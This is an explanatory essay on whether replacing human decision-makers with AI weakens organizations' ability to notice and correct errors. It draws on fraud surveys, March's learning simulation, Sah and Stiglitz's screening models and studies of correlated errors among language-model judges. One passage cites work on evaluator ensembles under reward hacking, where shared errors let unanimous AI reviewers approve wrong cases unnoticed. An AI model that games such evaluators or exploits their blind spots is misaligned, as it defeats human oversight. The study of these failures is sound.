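# Does replacing human decision-makers with AI make organizations worse at noticing and correcting errors?

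## What human decision points do in an organization

Most of an organization's decisions are small, such as whether to approve an invoice, shortlist a job applicant or refuse a benefit claim. Companies and public agencies have left some of these decisions to software for decades, and AI systems can now take over many more. Supporters of this change usually cite cost, speed and accuracy. Some organization theorists worry that an organization that stops using people for these decisions may get worse at noticing its mistakes, correcting them and adapting when conditions change. Researchers on AI risk propose a related but broader hypothesis, called gradual disempowerment, that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI takes over the work those institutions need.

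A decision node is a point in an organization where someone or something must judge a case before work goes on. For example, a manager who approves payments to suppliers has the formal job of comparing each invoice with the order and the delivery note, then approving or rejecting it. The manager also does work that a count of approvals per hour doesn't measure. The manager notices when a supplier changes its bank details a week before a large payment, or when its invoice numbers run 41, 42, 43 from month to month, which suggests it has no other customers. The manager asks the warehouse whether the goods arrived, and occasionally refuses to sign or tells the finance director that one department's bills look odd. After some years, the manager knows the work well enough to train a successor or to see that the approval rules are out of date.

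Fraud cases give a rough idea of how much this side work matters. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people cheated the organization they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees supplied more than half of the tips, and whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a hotline most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). A supervisor who approves payments is therefore also someone employees can tell about a suspected fraud. A firm that automates the approvals may lose that person unless it appoints someone else to hear suspicions.

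Sometimes a single question is enough to stop a fraudulent payment. In early 2016 hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nearly three dozen requests to move money out of the account of Bangladesh's central bank. One transfer, for $20 million, stalled because the hackers had written "fandation" for "foundation", as Fortune (2016) reported. Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked the central bank to clarify, and the central bank stopped it. But the checks of the time had failed to stop four other requests, worth about $81 million.

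### Noticing, correcting, adapting

Error detection means noticing that a decision, record or rule is wrong. Error correction means changing the decision or rule once someone notices the error. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change rules and practices when the environment changes. These are easy to confuse, and automation may well improve one while weakening another.

Fraud cases show that an organization can be slow to detect a problem and still change its controls afterward. The typical scheme ran for 12 months before anyone found it. Once they knew, 80% of the organizations changed their controls, according to ACFE, most often by adding or revising management reviews. Whether the new controls would catch the next fraud, which may look nothing like the last one, depends on the organization's adaptive capacity.

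The organization theorist Chris Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, held that an organization learns to the extent that it "identifies and corrects errors", and he distinguished two kinds of learning. Single-loop learning corrects errors without questioning the goal, like a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees. Double-loop learning questions the goal itself, as if the thermostat could evaluate whether 68 is the right setting. Software that blocks duplicate invoices is an example of single-loop correction, while someone who asks why the firm buys from this supplier at all is engaged in double-loop learning.

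Argyris thought that information systems could improve routine learning but get in the way of deeper learning. The top managers of a large newspaper installed a new financial information system, hoping it would calm the rivalry among them. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, hidden in the system, and the managers admitted that it had made their rivalry harder to deal with. This is one anecdote, told by an adviser who had doubted the plan from the start, but it shows how an organization can look more accurate while becoming harder to correct.

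Staber and Sydow (2001), in *Organizational Adaptive Capacity*, distinguish fitting present circumstances from adaptive capacity, the ability to cope with unknown future ones. They argue that the more closely an organization fits its present environment, the more damage a small change may do. But they concede that a firm investing in adaptive capacity may lose to better-fitted rivals before the future it prepared for arrives.

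### Slack, exploration and tacit knowledge

Organizational slack is time, money or staff beyond what current output requires. The term comes from Richard Cyert and James March, who in 1963 described it as the gap between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition together. Slack might matter here because noticing errors takes time that nobody has scheduled for it. A manager who handles four hundred invoices a day, rather than forty, can't ring the warehouse about one of them. Software that clears the easy invoices frees hours, but the firm decides whether to leave those hours with its staff or cut them to save money. Staber and Sydow favour tolerating some slack as a source of possible answers to unforeseen problems. Studies of company data have tried to measure whether companies with more slack do better.

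March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration, which is trying new possibilities whose returns are uncertain and distant, from exploitation, which is refining and using what the organization already knows how to do. In a payments office, exploitation means matching invoices to orders faster. Exploration might mean giving an unknown supplier a small trial order, or reviewing twenty invoices by hand after they passed every check, to see whether anything was missed.

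Exploration matters for errors because some mistakes produce no evidence until somebody departs from the rule. If the firm turns away every supplier without three years of accounts, it will never find out which of them would have been good. March argued that organizations drift away from exploration. The benefits of exploitation arrive sooner, more surely and closer to the people who act, so an organization that learns from feedback gets better at exploitation first. As its skill grows, the alternatives look less attractive, and it can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair try. March also built a simulation in which an organization's shared beliefs improve most when members are slow to adopt them. Both people and software can neglect exploration or make room for it. Many human offices never pick invoices at random for a second look, though an engineer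 can program software to do so.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words or records. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for it was "we can know more than we can tell", and the reference article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* adds that Polanyi counted hunches and informed guesses as part of knowing. The payments manager may feel that an invoice is wrong some minutes before finding the reason. In the fraud cases, 84% of perpetrators had displayed at least one behavioural warning sign. Colleagues could have seen many of these signs, and an invoice file would not contain them. (Hindsight surely helps here. Plenty of honest people must display the same signs.)

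Argyris gives a reason to expect that closeness to the work helps people correct errors. People near the work have concrete knowledge of each situation and can fix errors before they grow large enough to count as exceptional, while senior managers work from abstract figures that reveal mainly the exceptions. But Argyris also notes that a skill becomes rigid once it is tacit, and people cling to it even when it is producing the errors. So tacit knowledge may help a manager spot a bad invoice but also lead the same manager to hold up a change in how the office checks invoices.

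### Three forms of automation

How much of this a firm puts at risk depends on what it automates. In full replacement, the machine decides and no person reviews the case before the decision takes effect. For example, the software matches an invoice and pays it. In an AI-assisted decision, the machine recommends and a person decides, so a manager still opens each invoice and can override the recommendation. A common arrangement falls between these two, where the software clears routine cases and people handle only the exceptions.

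Exception handling deserves some suspicion because it keeps people in the office but shows them only the invoices the software flags. Staff have to deal with every false alarm, which is a correct invoice flagged as wrong. They don't see the misses, which are incorrect invoices that the software passes. They therefore get plenty of practice with false alarms and almost none with misses, and they gradually stop seeing what an ordinary invoice looks like.

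The idea is older than AI. Argyris described "management by exception" as a deliberate gap in managers' knowledge, combined with continual sampling for errors. Sampling is the part a busy firm can most easily drop. In another survey, ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organizations used some form of data analytics against fraud, and roughly half used exception reporting or anomaly detection, which was among the most common techniques.

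The three forms overlap in practice. If a manager accepts every recommendation after three seconds, the AI has, for most purposes, fully replaced the manager as the decision-maker.

Estimates of how far firms have automated management vary widely. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States said their firms had at least one software tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey defined these tools broadly, so a program that allocates shifts counts whether or not it uses AI. A study from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites an enterprise survey that puts the share among EU firms at 14.5%. Desmarais (2025) reported on research for the European Commission, which found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions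 that managers used to make.

EPRS also concluded that most such tools assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions, so full replacement was probably still less common in 2025. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a Conference Board survey in which 38% of 775 business leaders expected fewer middle managers as companies adopt AI. The survey result doesn't measure what companies have already automated.

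### The hypothesis and its rival

In *AI and Machine Learning*, Natarajan Balasubramanian draws on work with Yang Ye and Mingtao Xu to argue that firms narrow the variety in their routines and lose knowledge of causes and context when they substitute machine learning for human decisions. They then risk "learning myopia", too strong a focus on the here and now. Balasubramanian gives the example of hiring software trained on past decisions, which can choose five candidates out of a hundred in seconds but may pass over an excellent one who doesn't fit the statistical model. Balasubramanian argues that people differ from one another, learn from trial and error, and in many settings are still better at recognizing and correcting mistakes.

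That last point is an assertion, and the argument as a whole rests more on prediction than on measurement. Balasubramanian also notes that the research did not consider generative AI. This omission now matters a good deal, because a system that can read the correspondence and query a supplier is less narrow than a model that scores applications. But the hypothesis also holds that people who no longer make the decisions no longer learn the work, and better software doesn't obviously solve that problem.

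The rival view starts from the observation that organizations already miss errors, stay silent about the ones they see and resist change. Argyris was mostly criticizing people, although his thermostat example seems to support the worry about machines. In his account, subordinates withhold information or send doctored versions upward, and most organizations suppress questions about their underlying aims without realizing it. Human decision-makers also sometimes commit fraud themselves. Managers made up 41% of the perpetrators in ACFE's cases, and their frauds lasted a median of 14 months, compared with 8 for ordinary employees. In 19% of cases, the main weakness was that someone overrode an existing control.

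In MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Paul Cheek, a lecturer at MIT's business school, argues that the firms most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought algorithmic tools had improved their decisions, while 28% saw unclear accountability when a decision was wrong. Unclear accountability can hinder error correction because someone has to take responsibility for a mistake before anyone fixes it.

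So AI should be compared with real managers, taking into account their workload and their reasons for keeping quiet. A manager who read every invoice and feared nobody would outperform most software, but few firms employ one. AI systems should likewise be judged as firms actually run them, including after budget cuts.

ACFE's figures come close to such a comparison, and they show similar results for the two controls. Median losses were 55% lower in organizations with management review ($84,000 against $186,000) and 53% lower in those with proactive data monitoring ($70,000 against $150,000). These figures can't settle which control works better, because fraud examiners chose and submitted the cases, undetected frauds are missing, and a firm careful enough to have one control probably has several.

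The disagreement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose staff get 400 of 10,000 invoices wrong and their colleagues notice half of these errors, so 200 go unnoticed. Software gets 100 wrong, and people notice only 10 because hardly anyone is looking, so 90 go unnoticed. Error detection has fallen from 50% to 10%, but the firm is still better off. Now suppose conditions change and the old rules produce 1,000 errors whoever applies them. If the detection rates hold, 500 errors go unnoticed in the staffed firm and 900 in the automated one. The automated firm also has only 100 noticed errors, compared with 500, from which to work out that its rules are obsolete. If 100 is enough, as it may be, the hypothesis loses much of its force even where its premise is right.

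The strongest evidence for the hypothesis would be that, in comparable cases, machines' errors went uncorrected more often or for longer than people's. Evidence that automated offices were slower to change a rule after conditions shifted would also support it, as would evidence that staff stopped raising warnings once a machine replaced the person at a decision point, even though errors continued. The rival hypothesis would be supported if automated checks caught more real errors than the staff they replaced without producing an unmanageable number of false alarms, and if the organizations using them revised their rules at least as quickly. Records from before the automation would also support it if they showed that reviewers approved nearly everything. High accuracy on last year's cases does little to favor either hypothesis, because both are consistent with a machine doing well while conditions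 stay the same.

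## How the number and independence of checks affect missed errors

Many organizations use more than one reviewer. A large payment often needs two signatures, and in many European countries two radiologists read each screening mammogram. When AI takes over such reviews, an organization can keep the same number of checks and still miss more errors, because a second check helps only with errors that the first one missed. If both checkers tend to miss the same cases, the second adds very little.

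### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz modelled an organization that chooses among good and bad projects using evaluators who make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, every evaluator must approve a project before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a second evaluator looks at whatever the first rejected. If evaluators judge independently and each approves a given kind of project with probability p, a two-person hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a two-person polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

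Suppose two evaluators each independently approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. In a hierarchy, where both must approve, 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones pass. In a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones pass.

Whether accepting only 4% of bad projects makes the hierarchy the better choice depends on the stakes. Take 100 projects, half of them good, where a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. A single evaluator earns 40 − 10 = 30, the hierarchy earns 32 − 2 = 30, and the polyarchy earns 48 − 18 = 30, so a second evaluator adds a salary without raising earnings. If a bad project loses 4 instead, the single evaluator breaks even, the hierarchy earns 24 and the polyarchy loses 24. Sah and Stiglitz ask what should happen when two evaluators disagree. A second approval is worth requiring if the disputed projects lose money on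 average, and one approval should be enough if they make money. A payments office should probably require the second approval, since paying a fraudulent invoice usually costs more than delaying a genuine one.

(The labels depend on what counts as approval. If either of two radiologists can call a woman back for more tests, the recalls follow a polyarchy but the all-clears follow a hierarchy, because both readers have to find nothing. In the rest of this section an error gets through only if every checker misses it.)

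In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees that vote. A majority vote of three of these evaluators passes 89.6% of good projects and 10.4% of bad ones, which is better than a single evaluator on both counts but takes three reviews per project. Their 1985 paper had already shown that enough evaluators, arranged in alternating layers of hierarchy and polyarchy, can screen projects perfectly if their judgments are better than random, so the only obstacle is the cost of the reviews.

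AI seems to remove that obstacle, since one more automated review costs very little. But the result also depends on the evaluators being independent. The formulas multiply the evaluators' probabilities together, which is valid only if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the next.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Take two checkers who each miss an error with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same cases. Once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it with probability p + r(1 − p). Multiplying by p gives the chance that both miss it:

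P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two people each miss 20% of errors independently, they will together miss 4%. If an organization replaces them with two AI checkers that each miss only 5%, and the AIs' misses are also independent, 0.25% of errors will get through. But if the AIs are identical copies that give identical answers, their misses are perfectly correlated (r = 1) and 5% will get through, as many as with one copy. The organization would then miss slightly more errors than it did with the two people, even though each AI misses a quarter as many as each person did.

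The AI pair misses more errors than the two people only if the correlation between the AIs' misses, r, exceeds about 0.79. This threshold favors the people because it assumes their misses are unrelated. If the correlation between the people's misses is above roughly 0.06, even two identical copies of the AI miss fewer errors. Which pair does better therefore depends on the measured miss rate, p, and correlation, r, for both pairs.

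### How strongly language models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. In the second set, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on a wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

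That 60% measures how often two models fail in the same way once both have failed, while the formula's r measures whether they fail on the same questions. Both matter, because two checkers who fail on the same question still leave a disagreement for somebody to look into if their wrong answers differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

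Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, with 1,000 items from each of three collections. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.39. In one collection, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" model may only have agreed with a minority of the human labellers. But ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, because it was 0.44 on another task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

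Kohli converts these correlations into a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent judges that would supply the same information. Nine judges with r = 0.39 supply as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Such a panel therefore cannot achieve Sah and Stiglitz's perfect screening, even if the reviews are free.

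Newer models are more accurate, and their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot responses. The three models picked the better response 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). At an error rate of 8%, the formula implies that two such judges would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if they were independent. Pairs that are hard for every model don't seem to explain much of this overlap, because the correlation among the leading models barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by how weaker models did. They don't know the cause.

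### How strongly people's errors correlate

Human checkers also share errors, and the evidence for this is older. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side and trusting the majority, on the assumption that the programs would fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. In the study, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a missile-warning program without discussing it, and Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. Every version succeeded on more than 99% of the tests, yet two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence implies. On two tests, eight failed at once. Sharing a university didn't explain these joint failures, since the common faults that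 Knight and Leveson had analyzed turned up at both. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

Breast screening comes closer to an office with two reviewers. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers on average, and two radiologists who discussed their disagreements found 68.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, two radiologists would have found about 87%. The formula gives r of about 0.8 for these figures, higher than any of the average correlations between different AI models above. The true figure may be lower, because some radiologists may have dropped a correct suspicion after discussion. Some of the missed cancers may also have been invisible to anyone at the time, which raises r through no fault of the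 second radiologist.

The second radiologist still caught cancers that the first had missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist didn't know the first one's decision. The second reading raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

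Kohli's data suggest a much lower correlation for people. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These figures probably overstate people's independence, because Kohli drew the labels from a pool and treated the annotators as interchangeable. Kohli also used the majority's choice as the correct answer, so a mistake that most annotators made would count as correct.

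Nuclear safety engineers have used the same formula for decades to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at a task after failing at the previous one. Their standard handbook sets the dependence between the two failures at 5%, 14% or 50%. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody ever documented a basis for these values. Their own first estimates, from student operators on a simulator, range from 20% to 100%, but each is based on only one or two cases in which an operator failed at both tasks. These estimates also describe one person's successive actions, which may be more closely linked than two people's judgments.

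The table applies some of these correlations to the miss rates used earlier, 20% for a person and 5% for an AI.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation of misses | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, fully independent | 0 | 4.0% |
| Two people, near Kohli's estimate | 0.10 | 5.6% |
| Two people, as in the mammography figures | 0.80 | 16.8% |
| Two identical copies of one AI | 1 | 5.0% |
| Two different AIs, as in Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 2.9% |
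| One person and one AI, fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |

On these numbers, replacing two people with two AIs is mostly not a problem if the AI really is four times as accurate. If it misses 20% of errors, as it might after conditions change, two identical copies together also miss 20%, and any realistic pair of people does better. In the last row, a mediocre human checker paired with a good AI misses fewer errors than two good AIs, provided the correlation between the person's misses and the AI's stays below about 0.22. None of these studies reports that correlation, which an organization would want to know for its own cases before deciding whether to keep its reviewers.

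### Algorithmic monoculture

The same problem can arise across a whole industry. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same model, or models so similar that they fail on the same cases. Suppose fifty benefit offices each judge an unfamiliar kind of claim, and caseworkers in ten of them get it wrong. A claimant who moves, or an auditor who compares offices, can see that similar claims had different outcomes and ask why. If all fifty offices use one model, they probably all get the claim right. But if the model is wrong, every office is wrong, and none has a different result that the others could learn from.

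In hiring, a firm that wrongly rejects an applicant might notice its mistake if that person does well at a rival. If every firm's software rejects the same applicant, nobody sees that person do the job. Kim and colleagues simulated part of this with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms share one model, they interview the same people, and 75% get none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs.

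A single shared model also had benefits for applicants in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants got employers they liked better, because those who received offers had more to choose from. Sending out many applications also gave less of an advantage. But of the language-model arrangements, a single shared model was the worst at helping employers hire the best applicants. The best was for each firm to use a recent model from one of several companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but accuracy mattered more than diversity here. The simulated firms never learned how their hires turned out, so the claim that monoculture slows learning remains untested.

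Firms could end up with an AI monoculture without anyone choosing it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organization that gives each task to whichever person or AI has the lowest cost after allowing for risk. In the basic version, total cost is a weighted sum of each agent's own cost, so one agent normally gets the whole task. The sum leaves out the benefit of adding a second checker that makes different mistakes. If every firm chooses this way among the same products, many will buy the same one.

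Decision-makers could share the same blind spots before AI, since caseworkers in a national agency follow one rulebook and attend the same training. A shared model is easier to correct once somebody finds the fault, because its owner can fix it everywhere at once, while retraining the staff of fifty offices takes months.

### Can different models restore independence?

The evidence suggests that changing the prompt does almost nothing to make AI judges' errors more independent. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and made the models' output more random, and the nine judges stayed at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this slightly, to 1.9. Using models from different companies also helped little. Errors correlated only slightly more between models from the same family than between models from different families, and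 the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

Mixing strong and weak models may reduce shared errors only slightly, even though their errors are less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different providers. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that a lower correlation need not mean fewer shared errors, because a less accurate checker has more errors to share. For checkers with different miss rates p and q, the formula becomes pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Using the averages from Hossain and colleagues, two leading models that are each wrong 11% of the time would both be wrong on about 5.3% of cases. Replacing one of them with a small model that is wrong 34% of the time lowers this to about 4.8%,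 but the small model will also raise many false alarms. When the models voted, adding the small ones gave the best majority accuracy on one set of questions, but the three top models did better by themselves on the other.

Extra checks can be worth adding even if they are only partly independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton, who found that running several versions of a program may usefully improve reliability even when their failures are related.

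Giving the second checker different evidence may catch more errors than using a different model. Two models that read the same forged invoice can both accept it, even if different companies made them, while a check of the warehouse's delivery records could expose the forgery. The Colombian law study points in a similar direction, concluding that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding them in source material, not from consensus. For human readers, the equivalent precaution is to hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that researchers have studied this precaution very little and that the latest European guidance no longer recommends it outside research.

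### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas treat p as a fixed property of each checker. Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper explicitly takes each evaluator's error rates as given. In practice, these rates depend on effort, and a reviewer who knows someone else has already approved the invoice may look at it less carefully. That would raise both p and r, and it could happen whether the first checker is a person or a machine.

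Sah and Stiglitz say that they also ignored incentives, although an organization's structure affects which incentives it can offer. They also note that the mix of projects coming in depends on what the organization is likely to accept. This matters a lot for fraud, because people who submit false invoices will look for whatever gets through. If many firms use the same model, a trick that works on one firm works on all of them. Even if the AI's 5% miss rate is accurate for last year's invoices, it might then be far too low an estimate for next year's.

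Organizations can also use disagreement between checkers to decide which cases to examine, but correlated errors reduce that disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an error common to all the evaluators shifts their average score without making them disagree. It also cites a proof that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how often every member of a panel is wrong at once. If nine AI reviewers all approve a payment, their votes will look the same on a dashboard whether they are all right or all wrong. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of those.

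Every number in this section required someone to know the right answer. Knight and Leveson had a trusted reference program, the radiologists' misses were found when cancers appeared later, and Kohli had a hundred human labels for each item. Nobody can calculate p or r for a kind of error that nobody has defined, such as an eligibility rule that has become unfair, or a supplier who meets every written requirement but still shouldn't get the contract. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each project is already good or bad and evaluators can tell one another only yes or no, so a caseworker would have no way to report that a form contains the wrong question. In an automated office, reporting such a problem depends on whether someone has given the software a way to flag it and assigned a person to read the flags.

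## Simulations of organizations that learn with people and machines

The formulas for missed errors assume that an organization's rules are right and cover only how well its checkers apply them. But rules go out of date, and someone has to change them. Organization theorists have used computer simulations to study how this happens. March's 1991 simulation contains no machines, but it is a good place to start because several later researchers extended it.

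### March's model, step by step

In March's model, an organization with 50 members tries to get 30 facts right. The simulation randomly sets each fact to 1 or −1. In a payments office, one such fact might be whether suppliers without three years of accounts are a bad risk. At the start, each member is equally likely to believe 1, believe −1 or have no opinion on each fact, so a typical member begins with about ten right answers. The organization also has a code, the set of shared beliefs that it teaches its members and learns from them. The code is a bit like an office manual, and it starts out blank.

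In every period, members learn from the code, and the code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. Wherever the code takes a position that a member doesn't share, the member switches to that position with probability p1. If most of the better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. When p2 is 0.5, a margin of one changes the code half the time, and a margin of three changes it 87.5% of the time.

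Members in the model don't check their beliefs against the world or learn directly from one another. Beliefs improve only because the code is updated to match its better-informed members, including their mistakes, and members copy the code. Eventually all members hold the same beliefs as the code and learning stops, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

March ran each combination of settings 80 times. The organization ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly from members (high p2) and members learned slowly from the code (low p1). The code can learn nothing more from a member who has copied all of it. Copying quickly still helps the member in the short run, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member.

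A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a population in which everyone learned at the mix's average rate. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners, but because the fast learners got most of the benefit, March pointed out that individuals have no obvious reason to learn slowly.

March then added turnover and changing facts to the model. In each period, each member leaves with probability p3 and a recruit with random beliefs takes their place, while each fact reverses with probability p4. With p4 at 0.02, an average of 0.6 of the 30 facts reverse per period. March set p1 and p2 at 0.5 and compared organizations with and without turnover. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while, then fell to chance and fluctuated around that level. With turnover of 0.1, or about five people per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout the simulation. The recruits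 knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different and a few of those beliefs were right where the code was wrong.

Once everyone agrees and the code stops changing, an entry that is correct today is still correct t periods later with probability ½(1 + 0.96^t), which is 75% after 17 periods and 51% after 100.

### A one-fact example

Suppose there is only one fact, its value is 1, and all fifty members and the code have it right. Then reality flips to −1. Every member still agrees with the code, so no member changes. The code changes only if some member is right about more facts than it is, and none is, so the code doesn't change either. The organization stays wrong until reality happens to flip back.

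If each member leaves with probability 0.1 per period and a third of recruits believe −1, each of the fifty places has a one-in-thirty chance per period of being filled by a new recruit who is right. The chance of at least one such recruit in a period is 1 − (29/30)^50, or about 82%. A lone dissenter changes the code with probability 0.5 in that period, but is just as likely to adopt the code's belief. The organization may therefore need a few such recruits before one of them changes the code.

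With thirty facts, it is harder for recruits to correct the code. A recruit starts with about ten right answers, so if the code has twenty, it is more accurate than almost every new recruit, and their correct beliefs don't influence it. A recruit is more useful after learning most of the code, while still holding a correct belief where the code is wrong. In an office, that might be someone who has been there long enough to be credible but still does one thing differently.

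The simulation also makes error detection much easier than it is in practice. The true facts are built into it, so it can pick out the members who are right more often than the code. A real organization has to infer who they are from complaints, audits and losses. March's model is therefore mainly about whether anyone disagrees with the rules, and it assumes the organization will recognize which dissenters are worth copying. An automated firm with better records of how its decisions turned out might be better at recognizing those dissenters, even if it had fewer of them.

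### Two ways to put a machine in the model

March mentioned computers in the same paper, but in connection with a separate model of competition. He expected information technology to make a firm's results more reliable, often without raising their average much. This makes the firm less likely to finish last among many competitors, but it may also make it less likely to finish first. The learning model does not include computers, and the two ways of adding them described next are interpretations, not results that March reported.

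In the first, the machine adopts the code at once and never leaves, so its p1 is 1 and its p3 is 0. Software that applies the manual exactly as written is close to this. In the one-fact example, such machines never differ from the code, so any dissenter must be one of the people who remain.

| People left out of 50 | Chance per period that a correct dissenter arrives | Average wait, in periods |
|---|---|---|
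| 50 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 57% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0% | never |

The first replacements cost fairly little. Even with ten people left, the wait is short compared with the 50 periods that pass, on average, between reversals of a fact. The last few people matter most, because without them the code can't change at all. (With thirty facts the waits would be longer, since a recruit would also have to learn much of the code before having any influence on it.)

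In this version, the loss comes entirely from the missing people, because the machines never outvote anyone. A machine that matches the code is never right about more facts than the code, so it never joins the group whose majority counts. In a real office, the agreement of forty machines would probably count against the one clerk who disagreed. The problem isn't specific to machines, though, since an office of obedient people who never leave would get stuck in the same way.

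In the second interpretation, the firm regularly retrains or replaces its model, and each new version brings in outside knowledge, as a new recruit does. The new version could be much more accurate than March's recruits, whose beliefs were random. Suppose the code has 20 of the 30 facts right, and the firm puts a model with 25 right into forty of the fifty posts. All forty copies are more accurate than the code, so under March's formula the code comes to match the model almost at once, faster than any individual recruit could raise it from 20 to 25.

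It also adopts the model's five mistakes with the same near-certainty, because the forty copies make identical errors. Those mistakes last until the next retraining, unless enough of the remaining people become more accurate than the code and disagree with it. March noted that turnover would be much less useful if recruits were closer to the existing code, as a model trained mainly on the firm's own past decisions would be.

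A firm could also get its variety from experiments. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, used March's original program to extend the simulation, letting members change their beliefs at random. Experimenting helped a great deal up to a point, beyond which members discarded too many correct beliefs. Low levels of turnover also made up for members who copied the organizational code too quickly. Rodan expected experiments to work less well if the organization allowed them only on questions it hadn't settled, since nobody would then retest the settled ones. Software can easily run random experiments, but engineers who let it experiment only when its confidence is low impose much the same restriction.

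### Knowledge that never reaches the code

In March's model, everything a member knows can go into the organizational code. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, dropped that assumption by making some knowledge tacit, so that codifying it doesn't transmit it. Members can also learn directly from one another, and each has a location, so learning from a neighbour differs from searching further away. Calantone and colleagues describe their results as both qualifying and extending March's conclusions.

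Their assumption limits what a machine can learn from the code. If 6 of the 30 facts are tacit, the code stays blank on them, and a machine that learns only from the code can get at most 24 right. People can still pass the six on to each other, but only while there are people nearby to learn them. Turnover kept March's code from freezing, but here it also has a drawback. If a firm replaces most of an experienced clerk's colleagues with machines and the clerk then retires, the firm loses the clerk's tacit knowledge.

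The limit of 24 holds only if the machine learns solely from the code. A model trained on thousands of the clerk's decisions might pick up a pattern that the clerk could not have written down.

### Does machine learning narrow what an organization learns?

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that replacing human decision-makers with AI may make organizations worse at noticing and correcting errors. People deal directly with their surroundings and think about the substance of a case, so they develop different ways of doing the same job. Machine learning relies on formal statistical analysis, which Balasubramanian describes more plainly as using past data to find the most likely y for a given x. Because of this difference, they expect organizations to have less varied routines and less knowledge of causes and context, the two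 losses that lead to learning myopia.

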